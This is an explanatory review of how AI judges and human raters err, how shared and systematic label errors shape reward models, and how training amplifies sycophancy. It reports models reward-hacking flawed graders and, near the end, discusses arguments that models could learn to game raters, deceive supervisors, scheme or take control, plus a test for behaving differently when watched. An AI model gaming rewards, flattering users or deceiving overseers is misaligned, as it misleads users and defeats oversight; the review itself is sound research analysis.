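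A judge's preference for its own output is harder to isolate than position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the researchers didn't conclude that either model favored itself. Rewriting an answer in another model's style could help test for this preference, but it may also change the answer's quality. Zhao and colleagues falsely labeled answers as the judge's own, which tests how the judge reacts to the label but not to the style.

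Comparing judges from different companies doesn't always show whether a judge is biased toward or against its own company's chatbot. Suppose two companies each supply one chatbot and one judge, and both judges rate the chatbots as equal. The chatbots may be equally good and the judges fair, or the first chatbot could be better, with the first judge underrating its own company's chatbot and the second overrating its own. Liu and colleagues prove that verdicts from only two model families can't distinguish these explanations, whatever the order of the responses. Adding a judge from a third family can distinguish them if that judge doesn't favor either of the other two families.

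## Errors that several judges share

Many projects use a panel of AI judges from different companies and take the average or majority verdict. Like a majority vote among people, this reduces errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share.

### Why the error of an average levels off

Suppose n raters each score how much better response A is than response B. Each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The sum of the n errors then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

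variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Adding raters shrinks only the term divided by n, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of an average when a single rater's typical error is 10 points.

| Raters | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
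| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 |

With a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of raters is only as good as five independent ones. In general, n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.206, which is why they were worth only about 3.5. Treating all their votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so a correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

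The formula also works for right-or-wrong labels if each error counts as 1 and each correct label as 0. But the correlation can then come from a bias that raters share or from some pairs being harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are hard and half are easy, and each rater independently has a 45% chance of error on a hard pair and a 5% chance on an easy one. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21, although nobody is biased and a majority vote of enough raters would be right on every pair. In the first section's example, where all raters are always wrong on 15% of pairs, the correlation is 0.40, and a majority vote is wrong on at least 15% of pairs regardless of the number of raters. A low effective number of raters can therefore indicate shared bias, but it doesn't establish it.

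### Counting how often everyone is wrong

A simple test for shared error compares two numbers. One is the share of pairs on which all the raters are wrong. The other is the share to expect if their errors were independent, which is the product of their separate error rates:

excess = P(all wrong) − e₁ × e₂ × e₃

In the example where every rater mislabels the same 15% of pairs, each rater is wrong on 30.6% of pairs overall. If errors were independent, three raters would all be wrong on 2.9% of pairs, but they are all wrong on 15.5%.

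Differences in difficulty between pairs also produce excess shared errors. With the mixture of hard and easy pairs above, three unbiased raters are all wrong on 4.6% of pairs, compared with the 1.6% expected if all pairs were equally difficult. Comparing pairs of similar difficulty reduces this problem. The test also depends on the reference answers, because a mistake in one makes every rater who judged that pair correctly look wrong.

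### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena. They selected 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, in each of which a user had voted for one of the two responses. Five AI judges evaluated every comparison in both orders. A chatbot won a comparison only if the judge picked it both times, and otherwise the result counted as a tie. For 500 comparisons, the judges repeated the procedure twice more.

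| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same final verdict all three times | Kappa with the user's vote | System pairs where the judge did not reach the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.20 | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.22 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.27 | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.05 | 16 of 23 (70%) |
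| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.30 | 1 of 23 (4%) |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its final verdict on a repeat, yet its agreement with users was only modest, so its disagreements with them must be stable under these conditions. But the repeat figures don't fairly rank the judges by noise, because Haiku and Flash-Lite ran at temperature zero, a setting the other three didn't accept. A judge that always chose the first response would also repeat its final verdict 100% of the time, because swapping the order would turn every verdict into a tie.

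The last column covers whole-system win rates. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of chatbots in which one won at least 60% of the human votes. They repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons and checked how often a judge's verdicts favored the same chatbot as the full set of votes. A judge reached the human direction if its verdicts favored that chatbot in at least 95% of the samples of any one size. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them. When these judges share the voters' overall preference, their verdicts are less noisy than single votes.

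Han and Kim take the other judges' failures as a sign that bias, not noise, limits how much extra verdicts can help, which is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved. This is clearest for Luna, which reached a statistically significant conclusion opposite to the voters' on seven pairs, compared with two each for Opus and Sonnet. On most of the other pairs where Opus and Sonnet failed, their win rates were probably too close to 50%, and more comparisons might have settled them. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its low agreement.

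Han and Kim tested for shared error using the three cheapest judges, one from each company (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite). All three picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons. They all opposed the user's vote in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the vote were independent. Position bias can't explain the excess directly, because each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

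### A voter's slip or a shared mistake

Han and Kim caution that the reference is one person's vote. If a user clicks the response that most people would consider worse, every competent judge will disagree with that vote, even if the judges share no bias.

This could account for the entire result. Suppose users choose the less popular response 25% of the time, and each judge independently does so 15% of the time. Each judge will then oppose the vote in 32.5% of comparisons, and the test will expect all three to oppose it in 3.4%. In fact they will do so in

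0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ ≈ 15.6%

A slip rate of 25% is plausible, because the AlpacaFarm data imply, under similar assumptions, that crowdworkers disagreed with the most popular answer on about 26% of pairs.

But shared mistakes explain the numbers just as well. If users never slip, all three judges are wrong together on 15% of pairs, and each is independently wrong on 21% of the rest, then the observed rate is 15.8% and the expected rate is 3.5%. Both calculations assume the three judges were equally accurate. They probably weren't, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on that assumption.

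Han and Kim give two reasons to think that voters' slips matter a good deal. First, the excess was smaller for pairs of chatbots that voters clearly distinguished. Second, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which chatbot in a pair was better, and random slips should mostly cancel in a win rate. The second reason is weak evidence, because Haiku and Flash-Lite were each wrong about only one pair, so all three judges could not have shared more than one error. A bias toward long answers would also mostly cancel in a win rate if both chatbots wrote equally long answers.

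All five judges also rated the chatbots from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Random errors pull a chatbot's human win rate toward 50%, so they should have little effect on these two, which ranked near the middle. The judges seem to share some preference that voters lack, although the votes can't show whose preference is better.

In September 2026, Arena, the company that runs the voting site, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. A mixed panel can dilute that bias because each judge favors different responses. Han and Kim report another result that is more relevant to shared error. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, and even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

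The meaning of 60.6% depends on how reliably voters pick the response that most users would prefer. Let v be the chance that they do, and u the share of unanimous verdicts that favor that response. If voters are equally reliable whether or not the judges are right,

0.606 = u × v + (1 − u) × (1 − v)

| Voters pick the more popular response (v) | Unanimous judges oppose it (1 − u) |
|---|---|
| 60.6% | 0% |
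| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 39% |

If the judges were never wrong, two voters judging the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than by chance. That seems too low for responses that all twelve judges could tell apart, so the judges probably depart from users' preferences in some shared way. But the low agreement could also mean that the judges noticed differences that mattered little to users.

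Collecting more human votes on the same comparisons would help show whether the original voters or the judges were wrong. The three judges in Han and Kim's study all opposed the vote in about 370 comparisons. If voters' slips explained all of these disagreements, as in the first calculation, a new voter would side with the judges about 74% of the time. If the original votes were all correct and new voters never slipped, no new voter would side with the judges. One extra vote on each of the 370 comparisons would be enough to estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points.

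New voters may want something different from the person who wrote the prompt, so some of their disagreement would reflect a real difference in preference. More votes would also show only which response is more popular. Experts would have to check the responses to learn whether voters and judges both overlook a factual error.

### Panels measured against better references

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses the majority of 100 human labels as its reference, which avoids the problem of a single vote. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

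The study also checked whether differences in item difficulty could explain the correlation. It sorted the items into three groups by how divided the human labels were, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate in each group but breaks any other connection between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell to 0.060. Difficulty could account for somewhat more than this, because three groups are a coarse measure and an item that is easy for people may be hard for AI models.

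The judges also favored one wrong answer more strongly than they would through random slips, which is further evidence of bias. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of their answers were "contradiction", although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

The result was similar for preference pairs. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct answers, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

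| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote never clearly beat the best judge, but a project needs trusted labels to identify that judge. Without them, a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one. Han and Kim found similar results with pairs of judges. Requiring Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion for only 8 of 23 system pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other changed nothing, because both were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the other one.

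In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI items, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. Annotator models don't solve the problem either, because their estimates of the true labels can include the shared bias.

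### Shared errors among people

People may share fewer errors than AI judges, but the evidence is limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the three tasks with human labels, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges. As in AlpacaFarm, the comparison favors people because the human majority determined the correct answers. The ten labels were also drawn at random from all the human labels for each item, without tracking individual people across items, so the human correlation comes mainly from some items being more divisive than others.

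People can share errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants approved most of the wrong answers that a trained model argued for. We don't know how common such errors are in ordinary preference labels. Researchers could estimate this from MultiPref by taking the pairs on which both experts agree and checking whether both crowdworkers choose the other response more often than the product of their separate error rates, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent.

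Errors that human judges share also affect decisions about replacing those judges with AI. For such decisions, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test that repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's label and measures how agreement changes. The AI judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

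Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated labels with known correct answers, including two kinds of bias:

- With personal bias, each person's errors leaned toward certain labels, while the AI judge had no such leaning. The test still made better decisions than two earlier ones.
- With shared bias, one wrong label on each item attracted half of the errors. In one version this affected only people, and in another it affected the AI judge too. AI judges that were noisier than the people still passed less than 5% of the time.

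The shared-bias result offers only limited reassurance about preference labels. The simulated bias changed which wrong label people chose, but did not make them more likely to err on the same items. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so this kind of bias would have almost no effect. The simulation also kept the correct label the most common one, which means a majority vote among enough people would always select it, so it did not cover features such as fake links, which can lead most raters to the same wrong choice.

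Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the AI judge shares with people. A judge that fell for every fake link could even raise agreement and pass the test. On MultiPref, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. Gemini may have recognized quality more reliably than a typical rater, or it may have responded more consistently to the same superficial features.

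The test did well on a set of images with known labels, where people were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of AI model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Because people made so few errors, shared errors could affect only a few images.

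## What random and systematic errors do to trained models

Voting among raters doesn't remove the errors they share, so those errors end up in the reward model's training data. Random errors end up there too if a project collects only one label per pair. The two kinds of error affect the reward model differently, and training a chatbot against that model can widen the difference.

### Equal error rates, different reward models

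Suppose random flips reverse a fraction e of the labels. If raters would otherwise choose response A with probability p, the labels favor A with probability

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

An 80% preference becomes 68% when e is 20%. For any e below 50%, the more popular response still gets most of the labels, and at 50%, the labels for every pair split evenly.

Flips also shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns. At a flip rate of 30%, a two-point lead becomes 0.63 points and a four-point lead becomes 0.81. Detecting a slight preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without flips:

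| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

When raters' bias depends on a feature of the responses, more labels only make the reward model learn the bias more precisely. Suppose one response in every pair is better by 1.5 points, one is a paragraph longer, and the longer one is better half the time. Biased raters treat the extra paragraph as worth one point, so they choose the better response 92% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter. Unbiased but careless raters make the same number of errors, spread evenly over all pairs.

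| | Biased raters | Careless raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 23% | 23% |
| Learned value of being the better response | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Learned value of an extra paragraph | 1.0 point | 0 |

With enough labels, both reward models rank the better response first in every such pair, so testing their accuracy on similar pairs would not distinguish them. But a chatbot trained against the biased reward model gains two points by adding two paragraphs, which is more than it gains by giving the better answer.

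A systematic error does this kind of damage only if it favors some feature of the responses. If the project shuffles the order of the responses, a bias toward the left-hand one acts like random noise.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives another example with labels on a graded scale. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, while a systematic shift in the labels made almost no difference. The paper describes the shift as a calibration error, meaning that raters use the scale differently. Such an error need not favor any feature of the responses.

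### Training on randomly flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but with 30% flipped, their models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. Since guessing gives 50%, a model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

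The drop in accuracy is close to what you would expect from the smaller amount of usable information. By the formula above, flipping 30% of labels is like discarding 84% of them, or halving the dataset about 2.6 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the four datasets, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, so the flips should have lowered it by roughly 6% to 12%, and the actual drop was 6% to 15%. The reward models' predicted preferences also moved toward 50%, as the flip formula implies.

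Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on simulated labels. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

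Gao and colleagues compared uniform label flips, flips that were more common on close pairs, and random errors added to each response's score. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, so they conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise and not its type. But none of these errors favored a particular feature, so the conclusion doesn't extend to biases.

Label errors can also damage a reward model's scores while barely lowering its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained a smaller and a larger reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, flipping different shares of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16%, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

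Flipping half the labels left them with no information, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Random labels don't favor longer responses, so this preference must come from the model's starting point or from chance. When Wu used this reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the picks were no better than random ones, although the model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

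Later experiments on mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer, show that tolerance for noise varies widely. In work by Lv and colleagues (2025), a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe both results in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

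### AlpacaFarm's over-optimization experiment

A result from AlpacaFarm suggests that noise does more than slow learning. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on labels from crowdworkers, from a pool of simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped, and from a single GPT-4 annotator whose labels varied much less. For each source, they trained a reward model and then optimized against it with increasing force. Their methods included reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

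With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, the chatbots' win rates rose and then fell while their scores from the reward model kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimization. With GPT-4's labels, the win rates did not fall.

Further tests with best-of-n sampling pointed to the flips as the main cause. Win rates kept rising for the pool of simulated annotators without flips and for the single GPT-4 annotator. They declined when Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% or 35% of the pool's labels, but not when they flipped 17.5%.

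Random flips can have this effect because a project has a limited number of labels. A reward model trained on them will overrate some kinds of response by chance, and it will do so every time it scores such a response. The mistake affects the chatbot's training in the same way whether it came from bias or from random label errors.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses are of a poor kind that the reward model mistakenly scores above all others. The top-scoring response will be one of these 4% of the time in a set of 4, and 47% of the time in a set of 64. In a set of 1,024, the largest number in the AlpacaFarm experiment, it will almost always be one of them. Choosing the top-scoring response therefore mostly improves quality when the set is small, but becomes more likely to select a wrongly scored response as the set grows.

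A reward model trained on fresh labels would make different random errors but learn the same bias. Averaging the scores of several reward models trained on separate sets of labels therefore reduces the damage from noise but leaves the bias in place.

The experiment has an important limitation, because the same kind of annotator that supplied each set of labels also judged the resulting chatbots. If a chatbot learned to exploit GPT-4's tastes, GPT-4 would count that as an improvement. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge some of the chatbots against an older OpenAI model:

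| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated pool with flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Training on the noisy simulated labels did not improve the model, though the two simulated sources differ in more than noise. Crowdworkers' labels varied more than GPT-4's but produced a better chatbot, which suggests that GPT-4's systematic differences from people did more harm than the crowdworkers' extra noise. But crowdworkers also judged the chatbots, so their shared tastes counted as quality. These included a preference for longer responses, and best-of-16 sampling against a reward model increased the average response from 278 characters to 570.

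### How training amplifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let g be the score advantage of one kind of response over another, and c the size of the penalty. If all responses of a kind have the same score, the chatbot that best balances score against penalty has

new odds = old odds × e^(g/c)

A small advantage can therefore have a large effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 points to the learned score gap. With the penalty of 0.02 that AlpacaFarm used for human labels, the formula multiplies the odds of the favored kind of response by about 400, so a kind that made up 1% of the output would grow to 80%. Real training stops well before this limit, and performance in AlpacaFarm peaked after a few dozen steps.

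*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this reasoning to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The paper assumes unlimited labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, and proves that mild optimization then makes a chatbot agree more on a given prompt if raters' log-odds favor agreement on average.

Winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time on the tenth. The average log-odds are

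(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

so the learned reward slightly favors correction. A few flagrant falsehoods that raters reliably reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had expressed a wrong belief. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

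The 30% to 40% doesn't necessarily mean the raters were biased. A reward model that had learned neither the facts nor a preference for agreement would favor the agreeing responses on about half the prompts. These models favored them less often, and gaps in what the models had learned about particular facts may explain many of the remaining cases. The amplification occurs whatever gives the agreeing responses their advantage.

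AI labels can produce the same problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model scored responses on a list of named criteria, with weights fitted to an AI judge's preferences. The judge's instructions explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight. That weight could partly reflect other qualities of sycophantic responses. Because sycophancy is a named criterion, developers can forbid a positive weight for it, which they can't do for a bias that nobody has listed.

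### Experiments with structured errors

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. Each small model wrote example answers for the larger model to learn from, then compared pairs of the larger model's answers for DPO. Learning from the examples made the larger model more accurate than its supervisor. DPO training on the comparisons then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

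On the mathematics task, DPO helped when the comparisons came from an evaluator with the correct answers. With the small model's comparisons, DPO needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty also kept the larger model from unlearning mistakes in the examples. Versions of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels didn't solve the problem.

Ye and colleagues argue that the small model's errors are systematic, caused by failures of reasoning rather than lapses. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on random errors at the same rate, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from the errors being systematic.

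They also ran a version in which people had 30 seconds to a minute to compare answers to everyday instructions. Training on these labels gave results closer to those from reliable comparisons than to those from the small model's labels. Time pressure alone evidently didn't make people's judgments as harmful as the small model's, perhaps because the comparisons were easy. In both versions, the labels were more useful for deciding whether to replace an example with a model-written answer before retraining on the improved examples.

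Wu compared errors at equal rates. Reversing 30% of labels did little damage when they came from the clearest pairs, but nearly destroyed the reward model's signal when they came from the closest ones. This is surprising, since reversing a near-tie is a smaller mistake than reversing an obvious choice. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns. The experiment shows that the error rate alone doesn't determine the damage. However, the flips depended on difficulty, so it didn't test errors that favor a feature such as length.

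The most direct comparison of random and feature-based errors uses arithmetic problems instead of preference labels. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with a grader that had errors deliberately added. Gupta and Joshi report the accuracy figures used here.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% accuracy |
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
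| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

Models rewarded for "Certainly" kept some of their skill because the word tended to accompany ordinary reasoning. Rewarding "python" taught them to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. The grader's error rate also changed during training, because a model can learn to trigger a systematic error until nearly every wrong answer passes. Random errors stay equally common whatever the model does.

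Error rates were therefore not equal throughout. In another test, one grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accepted slight errors in only one direction. The one-sided grader made fewer grading errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed the models steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

Real AI judges have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi also review, describes training a model against a judge that tended to accept generic openings. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

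The cleanest test of the difference between noise and bias would be to flip the same share of preference labels at random in one run and in favor of longer responses in another, then train a chatbot on each set. None of these experiments did this. The test should use several strengths of optimization, because the two reward models could look equally good under weak optimization.

### Models that learn what raters will approve

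Some researchers worry that predictable rater errors could teach a model more than bad habits. Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith examines related arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

Cotra imagines a highly capable model that learns from human ratings on many kinds of task. Raters sometimes approve a response that isn't what the developers wanted, perhaps because they can't check a claim or prefer a comforting one. The model understands people well enough to anticipate these mistakes. Training therefore favors predicting what raters will approve over always doing what the developers intended, because it earns more approval where the raters are wrong and no less elsewhere. Cotra calls this "playing the training game" and warns that such a model would behave well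 under supervision but might deceive its supervisors, or take control from them, once that worked better.

A model can gain more approval by predicting raters' verdicts than by doing what was intended only if the raters' errors are systematic. If raters reject 5% of good answers at random, no strategy can do better than giving good answers, because a model can't predict which ones they will reject. If raters consistently prefer a wrong answer on 5% of tasks, a model that predicts their verdicts can win approval on all tasks, while a model that does what was intended wins approval on 95%.

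The evidence supports the early steps, that people make predictable errors and that training can exploit them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, people approved more wrong answers from the model after RLHF than before it. One arithmetic model studied by Egashira and colleagues switched to Chinese when the grader rejected every correct answer in English.

These experiments don't establish that the models learned to predict their raters, because a fixed habit, such as agreeing with users or writing in Chinese, explains the results just as well. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, sycophancy grows simply because high-scoring responses become more common, and the model doesn't need any idea of what a rater thinks. The experiments also can't show whether a model that did predict its raters would make their approval its goal.

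Carlsmith distinguishes a model that values high ratings for their own sake from what Carlsmith calls a schemer, which seeks them to gain power later. A schemer would have reason to earn good ratings even if every label were correct, so removing bias from preference labels would address only part of the concern. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

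Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a common reply, which is that reward strengthens whatever processes produced the rewarded behavior, without necessarily making reward the model's goal. A model also can't be rewarded for a strategy it never tries. Some training results fit this. In the arithmetic experiments, rare phrases that went with worse answers faded during training even though the grader rewarded them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six of eight biases planted in an AI judge were exploited within 68 to 478 training steps, while the other two never were.

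Cotra anticipates the reply and argues that a capable model with some other goal could still have reason to behave as its trainers want during training. Small models that find a keyword by chance provide little evidence about this, because the argument concerns models that could find such strategies by reasoning.

Changing the rater would help distinguish a model with a fixed habit from one that predicts its raters' judgments. Suppose a model has learned to invent references because its raters never check them. Researchers could tell it that a librarian will check every reference in the next batch, without training it on the librarian's ratings. A model that predicts its raters' judgments would stop inventing references until the librarian left, while one with a fixed habit would continue throughout.
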